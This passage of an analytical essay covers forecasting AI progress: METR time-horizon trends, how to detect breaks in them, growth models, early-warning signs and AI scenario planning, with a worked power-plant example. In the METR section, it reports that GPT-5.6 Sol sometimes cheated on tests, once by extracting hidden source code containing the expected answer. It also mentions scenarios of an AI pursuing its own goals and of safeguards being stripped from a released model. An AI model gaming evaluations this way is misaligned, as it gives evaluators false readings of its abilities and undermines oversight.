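The choice of window alone changes the answer 23-fold. Even within the middle row, METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of about 120 to 600 hours. These numbers are illustrative, not a current forecast, because the table predates a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction made little difference to the middle trend, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the corrected doubling time at about 129 days.

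According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally reported a doubling time of seven months but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. Only six data points supported the faster rate, so a careful forecaster had good reason at the time to stay with the longer record.

The January trend fitted to the shortest record has predicted best since then. METR released a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, and that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The three January trends would have predicted about 14, 24 and 49 hours for a model released in September, when Astra came out, and a 40-hour week is closest to 49.

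This is only one comparison over nine months, during which METR changed its tasks. It also can't show that the faster pace will continue to 2027. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figures show no sign of this yet.

A measured doubling time can also change when AI hasn't, so people who follow only the headline number may think progress has sped up. In January, METR switched to a larger set of tasks, which cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

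### Finding a break after the fact

Epoch AI looked for a break in its Capabilities Index by fitting two straight lines that meet at a bend. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it dates the bend to April 2024 and finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year afterwards, up from about 8.

A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, and anyone who tries every possible date for the bend will often find one that is due to chance. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how much stronger the evidence has to be when the date is unknown. For a change in a single number, the usual threshold of two standard errors rises to about three.

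Results from after Epoch chose the date of the bend are a better test. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Thirteen months later, the old pace would have given a best score of about 158, and the new pace about 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, so the 2026 data fit the newer trend. But Epoch's analysis used data up to December 2025, about 20 months after the bend, and confirming it took most of another year.

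METR's assessment of Anthropic came similarly late, 13 months after the company's speed-up began. Outsiders could hardly have recognised the speed-up sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against that view.

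The difference between a jump and a faster pace matters a great deal for forecasts. A single jump worth six months of progress leaves AI six months ahead of the old trend indefinitely. If the pace doubles instead, AI is six months ahead after half a year and two years ahead after two years. Both cases are equally far above the old trend at six months, so to tell them apart then, a forecaster has to look at how AI progressed during those months, and there may be only two or three models from that period.

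The size of the break at Anthropic is still uncertain. According to Infobae, METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration was a return to normal. METR's estimate is also lower when it includes every developer's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Epoch's index of the best public models shows no second bend, since Astra scored so close to the trend line that began in 2024. Progress could be accelerating inside one company without yet showing in the industry's public results.

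Access to the data doesn't guarantee early recognition either. As Rodriguez recounts, Anthropic's August risk report judged that its models had not reached the company's threshold for doubling the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR agreed that those models posed little catastrophic risk, so any delay in recognition may have done no harm this time. A delay would matter more with a system that could do serious harm within months of crossing the threshold.

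### When the tests run out

METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person a time *t* is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find *h* reliably, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. But its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which it used for most of 2026, has only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

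Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

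An experiment by METR (2026) shows how fragile such a result can be. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve can drop more steeply, because there are no very long tasks to constrain its far end. Excluding the tasks METR had made public, which is a reasonable choice, cut the original estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizon would then have grown by only about a third from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, instead of more than doubling.

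Most of these choices barely affect the results for older models, which fail many of the tasks, but they distort the newest point on the chart, where a break would first appear.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When it checked estimates against real times, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relied on a small and biased sample of people. If their times were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious because they change the doubling time. The middle of the range can also have few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons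 rose from about one hour to four during 2025, a range in which METR then had just 14 tasks.

Cheating caused an even larger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
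|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 20 months of progress, using the January estimate of the doubling time since 2023. METR considers none of the figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, partly because of other benchmark scores and partly because of the long-term trend. Relying on the trend is sensible for judging one model, since most models fall near it. But a forecaster who uses the trend to interpret an ambiguous result can't then use that result to check whether the trend has broken.

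Harder tests remove the ceiling for a while. The new version of METR's suite includes much longer tasks and some that a program can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of the tasks a program can't mark, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The exponential trend nevertheless continued on tasks that a program can mark. A break could therefore occur in coding long before one occurs in research judgement, or the other way round, and a single chart would not show this.

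New tests also have no past results to compare against. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years, which leaves little time to establish a trend and then see it break. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has more realistic data, from the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam argues from OpenAI's data that horizons on real work are growing far more slowly than those on METR's chart, and that the gap is widening. He may be right about the pace, but seven months of data can't show whether it has changed, because nobody knows what it was before March.

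In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that claims of acceleration need a scale on which each extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for heat, and that AI has no such scale. Better tests wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose the best model's horizon is 1 hour, then 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years. Progress accelerates if one counts hours but stays constant if one counts doublings, and one can't tell from the data which is the right measure of ability.

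This is a good objection to the claim that AI is getting smarter twice as fast, but a weaker one to a forecast about the measured quantity itself. If a trend implied that no model would reach 40 hours before 2028 and one reaches it in 2026, the trend has failed whatever scale is used, though this doesn't settle whether the failure matters to a hospital or a government.

### Models with acceleration built in

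Some forecasters avoid the search for a break by using a model in which growth speeds up by itself. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman did this for the output of the world economy over the past 12,000 years. Without its random part, his model is roughly

dY/dt = aY^(1+b),

where *Y* is world output and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is zero, output grows at a constant percentage rate. If *b* is positive, the growth rate rises with output, because a larger economy supports more people and more invention. Output then reaches infinity after 1/(bg) years, where *g* is the current growth rate. With *b* = 0.5 and growth of 3% a year, that is 67 years.

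Roodman added random shocks to the model, so it gives a range of histories instead of a single curve. A century of good or bad shocks can bring an industrial revolution forward or delay it. An apparent change of regime in the historical record may therefore be a single process that has sped up, helped by favourable shocks. When he fitted the model to the historical estimates, its median date for infinite output was 2047. He didn't expect output to become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable and that something outside the model would have to change.

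Roodman's model assumes that the same constants applied to early farmers and to modern economies. Growth over the past half century has been slower than the model predicts. Either the economy has had 50 years of bad luck or the process has changed, and the model can represent only bad luck. So although the model allows for accelerating growth, a forecaster who uses it can still miss other kinds of break in the trend.

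METR tried a similar curve on its own data, a hyperbola that also reaches infinity at a fixed date. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better. That was fair evidence against runaway growth up to then, but we can infer little from it about what happens once AI does a large share of AI research. METR rejects S-curves because small differences in early data would imply very different ceilings.

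*AI 2027* also builds in acceleration, but it describes the cause, which is AI doing more and more AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that their account up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than what followed, partly because the later years were further off and partly because AI's effects begin to compound in 2027. For the first part they could extend existing trends, but for the second they had to estimate how strongly a process that had hardly begun would speed itself up. Their warning at least tells readers when to start doubting the forecast. Roodman's ranges contain no such warning, because they rest on the assumption that the rules stay the same.

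### Warnings before the break

A different approach looks for signs that a system is about to change. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described such signs for lakes, the climate and financial markets. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If *x* is the distance from the normal state and *e* is a new shock, the simplest model is

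x_(t+1) = φx_t + e_t.

A disturbance of 8 shrinks to 1 after three steps if φ = 0.5, but only to 5.8 if φ = 0.9. The variance of *x* is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), so it is roughly four times as large at φ = 0.9. An observer might therefore see a system recover more slowly and vary more before it tips. φ plays the same role as the gain of a feedback loop that takes one step to complete, so in principle the method could detect a rising gain without measurements of the loop's parts.

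False alarms are common. Variance also rises if the shocks get bigger, and recovery seems slower if one bad month tends to follow another for reasons unrelated to any approaching break. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that collapsed by chance and found that the warning signs often appeared before the collapse, so researchers who pick out past disasters and look for warnings will find too many.

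The rarer breaks are, the less reliable an alarm is. Suppose a break occurs in 5% of five-year periods, and an indicator detects 80% of breaks but also gives a false alarm in 20% of the periods without one. Out of 1,000 periods, 40 will have a correct alarm and 190 a false one, so an alarm will be right about 17% of the time. That might justify a small precaution, such as collecting more data, but would hardly justify halting AI training.

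The method also misses breaks that come from outside. A new training technique or a sudden ban can change AI's course without a gradual loss of stability beforehand. The records of AI capability are probably too short for the method as well. METR's January table covered 14 models, but an analyst would need almost 100 observations before a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.8, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level.

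Daily figures, such as the price of renting AI chips or the share prices of AI companies, could supply enough data, but they would be more useful for spotting an approaching fall in investment than a jump in AI capability. Capability has no normal state to return to, so an analyst would first have to subtract a trend and study what is left. If the trend she subtracts rises too slowly, successive models will lie above it, which looks just like a system that has stopped recovering from shocks. She would therefore need to know whether the trend had changed before she could use the warning.

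## How scenario planners handle feedback and breaks

Warnings of a break in the trend may come late or not at all, so people may have to prepare before they know whether one is coming. Scenario planners do this by describing several possible futures and looking for plans that would work reasonably well in all of them.

### Preparing for more than one future

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. Two nuclear powers had never fought each other, so he had no past cases to extrapolate from. Instead he wrote imaginary sequences of events to find the points where a decision could change the outcome. A government that had prepared only for a surprise attack, for example, might have no plan for a crisis that built up over several weeks.

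In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues developed scenario planning at the oil company Shell. Wack separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. He pointed out that heavy rain at the head of the Ganges makes a flood downstream certain within days. In the oil market, demand was growing quickly and the exporting countries had good reasons to limit supply, so he expected a sharp rise in prices but couldn't say exactly when. When prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Shell's managers had already thought about what they would do.

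Someone planning for AI can make a similar distinction. The data centres that companies are building now largely determine how much computing power they will have next year, but how governments will react to the systems trained in them is still uncertain.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a more mathematical approach, robust decision making, at RAND in 2003. Planners start with a plan, use a computer to test it under thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the combinations in which it fails, and improve it. This differs from the usual method, in which planners agree on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. Researchers have applied robust decision making to the Colorado River. People who disagreed about the future climate could still agree that a plan would leave the region short of water if the river's flow fell below a certain level.

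These methods are most useful when the best plan doesn't depend on a disputed probability. Suppose one expert gives fast AI progress a 30% chance and another gives it 80%. If the same plan is best under both estimates, planners can act without settling who is right.

### From drivers to signposts

Planners begin by choosing drivers, the factors most likely to change the outcome. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, listed 25 drivers and kept nine. It gave each a yes-or-no definition. For example, automated AI research counts as a yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. A multilateral safety agreement counts only if it is binding and at least 20 countries or regions join, including the United States, the EU and China.

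Nine yes-or-no drivers give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The Centre looked at pairs and triplets of drivers and discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. For instance, it ruled out combinations in which one developer is a year ahead of all its rivals but the United States is less than a year ahead of China, unless an international agreement coordinates development. The four exclusions it describes would leave 210 combinations if applied strictly. Grouping the remaining combinations into about ten stories took much more judgement than checking for contradictions.

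Some of the exclusions are also debatable. The Centre left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought this outcome unlikely. That is reasonable when the aim is to prepare for trouble, but readers cannot infer how likely bad futures are from their share of the set. The Centre also left out scenarios in which a race between the United States and China escalates without automated AI research. But governments could race because they expect such research to arrive, as Fisher and Severini feared.

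The next step is to state how the drivers affect one another. The Centre chose drivers that were as causally independent as possible, so that each would add something new to the scenarios. This makes the drivers easier to combine but hides the links between them that create feedback. A planner can restore these links by drawing arrows between the drivers. For example, faster AI progress increases public opposition, which makes a binding agreement more likely, which in turn slows progress. Only the last arrow reverses the direction of the change, so the loop dampens it. A loop with an even number of reversing arrows, or none, amplifies change, such as when fast progress starts a race between governments that may speed up progress further.

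Planners then place branch points, the events after which two stories separate. The Centre wrote its scenarios year by year, and scenarios with similar early years shared the same text until a distinctive event occurred. A planner who wants probabilities can attach a conditional forecast to each branch, such as the chance of a treaty given a major accident. The Centre decided against this because it wanted policymakers to consider every path seriously.

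For each branch, the planner also needs signposts that appear early enough for people to act on them. If a retraining programme takes three years to set up and the signpost gives one year's warning, work on the programme has to begin before the signpost appears.

The last step is to revise. The Centre consulted 20 experts, and some questioned its assumption that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, so it wrote two endings, one with a war and one with a long rivalry. It also changed another ending after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models. It acknowledges that even one or two months of AI development can substantially change the expected path, so a set of scenarios can become outdated before it is published.

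### How different designs treat society's response

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They completed the "race" ending first, then added a more hopeful branch, the "slowdown", which starts from roughly the same premises. The two split in late 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using a powerful AI system that may be pursuing its own goals.

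This design shows clearly how much could depend on one decision, but it includes only one path for society before that point. It leaves out what would have happened if public opposition had slowed data centre construction in 2026, or if an accident had led to strict rules before the committee met.

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments, companies and others. These exercises can reveal reactions that a writer working alone would miss, but 25 is few enough to miss unlikely outcomes. An outcome with an 11% chance of occurring in each exercise still has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 25 of them.

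The two endings also aren't necessarily equally likely. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligent AI, calls the race the only realistic path in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) and describes the slowdown as "an exercise in hope". The criticism is partly unfair because, as MIRI acknowledges, Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't intend the slowdown to be realistic. But a planner needs to know whether a good outcome depends on sensible decisions or on repeated good luck.

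The AI Futures Project's later forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown and don't include separate scenarios for how society might respond. This lets forecasters test their model of the technology without also predicting what Congress will do, but anyone who wants a real-world date also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how long it would delay each milestone.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and in whether one developer or several lead the field. The stories include society's responses. In one ending, a company publishes the weights of a capable model with safeguards against misuse, and researchers find a way to remove the safeguards. Criminals use the altered model for a wave of cyberattacks, people protest in major capitals, and the United States, the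 EU and China ban the open publication of large models. Developers then build more powerful closed systems for cyber defence, which completes a feedback loop between the technology and society's reaction to it.

The Centre left public backlash out of its nine drivers. It defined backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress, and dropped it because it affects the outcome through other drivers, such as an international agreement. It also dropped job loss, which it treated as a result of more capable AI. Yet job loss could also cause a backlash, which could lead to an agreement that limits AI. Leaving out both makes the set of drivers easier to manage, but it means the Centre never varied backlash systematically across the different technical futures.

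The Centre's scenarios and *AI 2027* are not fully independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's 20 experts, and the Centre's team took early ideas for drivers from *What 2026 Looks Like*. Agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never consulted each other.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) combine technology and society more explicitly in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*. They imagine someone in the 1930s trying to foresee the effects of an atomic bomb. Physicists completed the bomb in 1945, near the end of a world war, and a rivalry between two armed blocs followed. Had they completed it in the early 1930s, during an economic depression and the rise of extremist movements, it might have had very different effects. A planner who knew how the bomb worked could have foreseen little of its impact without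 a view of the world it would enter.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen therefore recommend writing one set of scenarios for AI and a separate set for society, then "injecting" each AI scenario into each society. Their example is software that finds connections between research in different fields. If universities are already breaking down the barriers between departments, the software could speed up collaboration. If departments stay separate, even very good software may make little difference.

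This method makes it hard to overlook a combination, but a simple grid doesn't show events in order. For example, the software might encourage a university to merge departments, and the merged departments might then demand different software. Some cells in the grid may also be far more likely than others if the technology changes society. Virmajoki and Laakkonen recognise that AI and its surroundings change each other, so a planner could repeat their method in rounds, revising the society after each injection and then the AI.

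In a role-play, the players produce the reactions themselves, and each player's move changes the situation for everyone else. The designer therefore doesn't have to write every reaction in advance. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares role-play with other tools, including novels, expert surveys and trend extrapolation. Novelists need to entertain, which can lead them towards extremes and human-like robots. Experts writing within one discipline often predict poorly, partly because they overlook feedback.

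Avin found few realistic role-plays about AI, which led to the development of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise. Players represent AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China, competing to develop radically transformative AI. The exercise was free-form when it began in 2018 and gained stricter rules in 2019.

The results of a role-play depend heavily on who takes part and how well the organisers run it. A researcher playing a president doesn't face voters, donors or an angry cabinet, and may take risks that a real president would avoid. Running the game many times would show more reliably how such players behave, but they would still differ from the people they represent.

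Every design also makes assumptions about who has the power to act. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog about testing policies against detailed scenarios, one reader objected that many scenarios rely on a pause that no one has the authority to order or enforce. Another suggested marking down any plan that works only if a major actor acts against its incentives. A third replied that leaders such as Trump often don't follow their country's incentives. A planner can allow for this by asking what happens if a leader acts on impulse, in either direction.

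### A worked example

Suppose an electricity company has to decide whether to build a power plant for AI data centres. Its analysts give fast AI progress a probability of 0.4, where "fast" means the pace AI would reach if nobody held it back. They think governments will impose a binding slowdown on new data centres with probability 0.5 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is not. The overall probability of a slowdown is

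0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show what happens when an analyst forgets that governments react to the pace of AI.

| Branch | Slowdown depends on progress | Slowdown treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, slowdown | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fast progress, no slowdown | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Slower progress, slowdown | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Slower progress, no slowdown | 0.54 | 0.44 |

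An analyst who treats fast progress and a slowdown as independent has the right overall chance of each. But she gives the combination of the two half the probability it should have, and overstates the chance of fast progress without a slowdown by about half.

The link also makes the phrase "assuming no slowdown" ambiguous. If the analysts learn that governments have not imposed a slowdown, the probability that progress was fast falls to 0.20/0.74, or 27%, because fast progress would often have provoked one. If they instead imagine a world where governments can't impose one, the probability stays at 40%. The AI Futures Project's dates seem to be for the second case, so the absence of a slowdown isn't a reason to expect them to prove right.

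Now suppose a signpost appears that is three times as likely under fast progress as under slower progress, such as an AI system completing a month-long engineering project. The odds of fast progress were 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. Multiplying them by three gives 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. The probability of a slowdown rises as well:

0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 0.37.

This calculation uses a technical observation to update a political forecast, and it assumes that the signpost only reveals how fast AI is progressing. If the news also alarms voters and raises the chance of a slowdown under fast progress from 0.5 to 0.7, the overall probability of a slowdown becomes 0.50. A planner should therefore ask whether a signpost might cause a response as well as predict one.

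The company is considering whether to build a large plant now, build a smaller one that it can expand in stages, or wait. The table gives its profit in each branch, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Fast, no slowdown | Fast, slowdown | Slower, no slowdown | Slower, slowdown | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant now | 120 | −40 | 25 | −40 | 60 |
| Build in stages | 70 | 20 | 30 | −10 | 50 |
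| Wait | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 120 |

Regret is the gap between what a plan earns in a branch and what the best plan would have earned there. The large plant's regret is highest, at 60, if progress is fast and governments slow it down, because the company loses 40 when it could have made 20. Waiting has its highest regret, 120, in a boom. Building in stages never earns more than 50 less than the best plan, so it has the smallest maximum regret.

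Building in stages also has the highest expected profit, at 33.6 million, compared with 27.1 million for the large plant and 23.6 million for waiting. But if the analysts had left out society's reaction and treated the slowdown as independent, they would have calculated 36.2 million for the large plant and 34.6 million for building in stages, and recommended the large plant.

Given the analysts' two conditional probabilities for a slowdown, building in stages has the highest expected profit whenever the chance of fast progress is above 20%, so they don't need to agree about the pace of AI. The government's reaction matters more. If the chance of a slowdown after fast progress were below about 35%, instead of 50%, the large plant would have the highest expected profit even with the chance of fast progress still at 40%. The company would therefore learn more from following energy and AI legislation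 than from refining its forecast of benchmark scores.

Choosing the plan with the smallest worst regret ignores how likely each branch is, so a one-in-a-million boom counts as much as a likely one. The choice can also depend on plans that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a giant plant that would earn 200 in a boom but lose 150 in any slowdown. Its worst regret is 170, so the company would reject it. But it raises the best result in a boom from 120 to 200, and the worst regret is then 130 for building in stages and 80 for the large plant. The large plant now looks best, although neither plan has changed. For these reasons, regret works better for finding the conditions in which a plan fails than for choosing a plan automatically.

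### Triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance the triggers that would lead a government to review its assumptions. Language models drafted most of their report under human review, so its recommendations are best judged by the reasons given for them.

The report proposes revising plans based on long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. It also suggests watching five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic effects, investment in computing power, and capabilities that matter for national security.

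But Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a fixed policy. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement dramatically changed policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what it means when AI reaches one, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

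The 50% trigger shows the problem. In Anthropic's data, AI contributed to nearly all research tasks but completed none on its own, so it is either well past the threshold or has hardly begun to approach it, depending on what "substantially automated" means. A planner could avoid this by defining the trigger more strictly, for example as the share of research tasks that take people less than a tenth of the time they used to, and by naming an outside body to measure it.

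A trigger that only starts a review also doesn't need to be as reliable as one that halts AI training, because a false alarm wastes only some of the government's staff time. But a review is easy to ignore, and a binding commitment may be the only thing that works when a company is under pressure to continue. The Centre for Future Generations considered a driver in which a leading AI company crosses a safety threshold that should force it to pause, and said it was very uncertain whether the company would find a way to carry on. Automatic triggers therefore need a clear definition and someone who can enforce them.

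Different decisions also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Measurable changes in employment and wages can trigger help for workers. But ordinary retraining might not be enough if many jobs disappeared suddenly, and even a gradual response needs programmes that take years to legislate and set up. Governments should therefore start building these programmes before they know whether they will need them.

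Some investments don't need a trigger because they are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The report's examples include technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. By the report's own account, many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready on the shortest credible timelines.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one even when it must be less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave a higher figure on average, although an invasion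 followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

Philip Tetlock found a similar effect when he tested scenario exercises on experts. He had them divide the possible answers to questions such as whether Quebec would leave Canada into increasingly detailed scenarios, then judge the probability of each. The probabilities added up to well over 100%. The experts who drew on many different ideas, and who usually made better forecasts, were the most easily misled, perhaps because they found it easier to imagine how each scenario could happen.

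Making the probabilities add up to 100%, as in the power plant example, removes only part of the error. If one branch has a gripping story and the others have a sentence each, people may still give the first too high a probability. Planners can reduce this bias by describing every branch in similar detail, or by asking people who haven't read the stories to estimate the probabilities.

The Centre for Future Generations gives no probabilities for its ten endings, though its key takeaways include the claim that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Readers may supply their own probabilities, and endings laid out side by side can look equally likely. Readers could criticise a rough probability with a clear warning more easily than an impression left by the layout.

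Scenario writers also leave things out. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, studied these omissions with the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants name a technology's direct consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on. One of their four technologies was a "griefbot", an AI avatar that imitates a dead relative. Families might talk to such avatars every day, then sue one another over their misuse, and eventually overload the courts.

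The researchers ran the exercise with 42 experts, 42 members of the public and a group of AI agents. The experts named fewer risks than the agents, and their risks were usually less systemic, meaning less likely to spread widely through society. But other experts rated the human experts' risks as more likely to occur. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the researchers ran them 30 times for each technology and filtered the results for systemic risks. It also can't show which risks will occur. Fröhling and colleagues recommend using AI to widen the list of risks and people to judge it, which seems sensible, though a longer list could still miss an important surprise.

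Planners can also think of a development and then leave it out. The Centre's original list of 25 drivers included public backlash and a company crossing its own safety threshold, but the Centre dropped both to keep the final set small, at nine drivers. By the autumn of 2026, local opposition was stopping data centres, and Anthropic had announced that it had met one of its own safety thresholds.

Planners reply that a scenario doesn't have to come true to be useful. Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing for difficult futures often produces tools that also work in easier ones. For example, a government that had trained staff to investigate AI cyberattacks could use them after an accident that no scenario had described. The argument is less convincing when the surprise differs in kind from what planners prepared for, such as a sudden collapse in AI investment. A planner can also reserve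 some probability for outcomes outside all the scenarios and ask which plan would be cheapest to reverse. In the power plant example, that would favour waiting or building in stages.

There is little evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions. Shell's success in the 1970s is the most famous case, but it is one company, and nobody knows how it would have done without its scenarios. Experiments offer somewhat better evidence. In 2017 Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery, and gave them either scenarios or forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose policies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The experiment shows that scenarios can change choices in the way planners intend, but not that those choices would lead to better results in a real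 fishery, let alone in AI policy.

Researchers could test whether officials plan better for AI with a set of scenarios than with a single forecast. They could randomly give teams of officials one or the other, ask each team for a five-year plan, and then test the plans in a role-play whose events no team had seen. The results would depend on how realistic the role-play was, but they would measure how well the plans worked when surprises occurred, not just how much the officials enjoyed the exercise.

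Planners can fairly answer that relying on one forecast hasn't been shown to work better, and that scenarios cost little compared with the decisions they inform. Kokotajlo and colleagues also value concrete stories because other people can openly disagree with them and check later who was right. These arguments are strongest for cheap preparations that help in many futures. Scenarios offer less guidance on major choices that are hard to reverse, such as whether to let companies publish the weights of their most powerful models. For these choices, there may be no plan that does well in every scenario, so a government still has to judge which scenarios are most likely.
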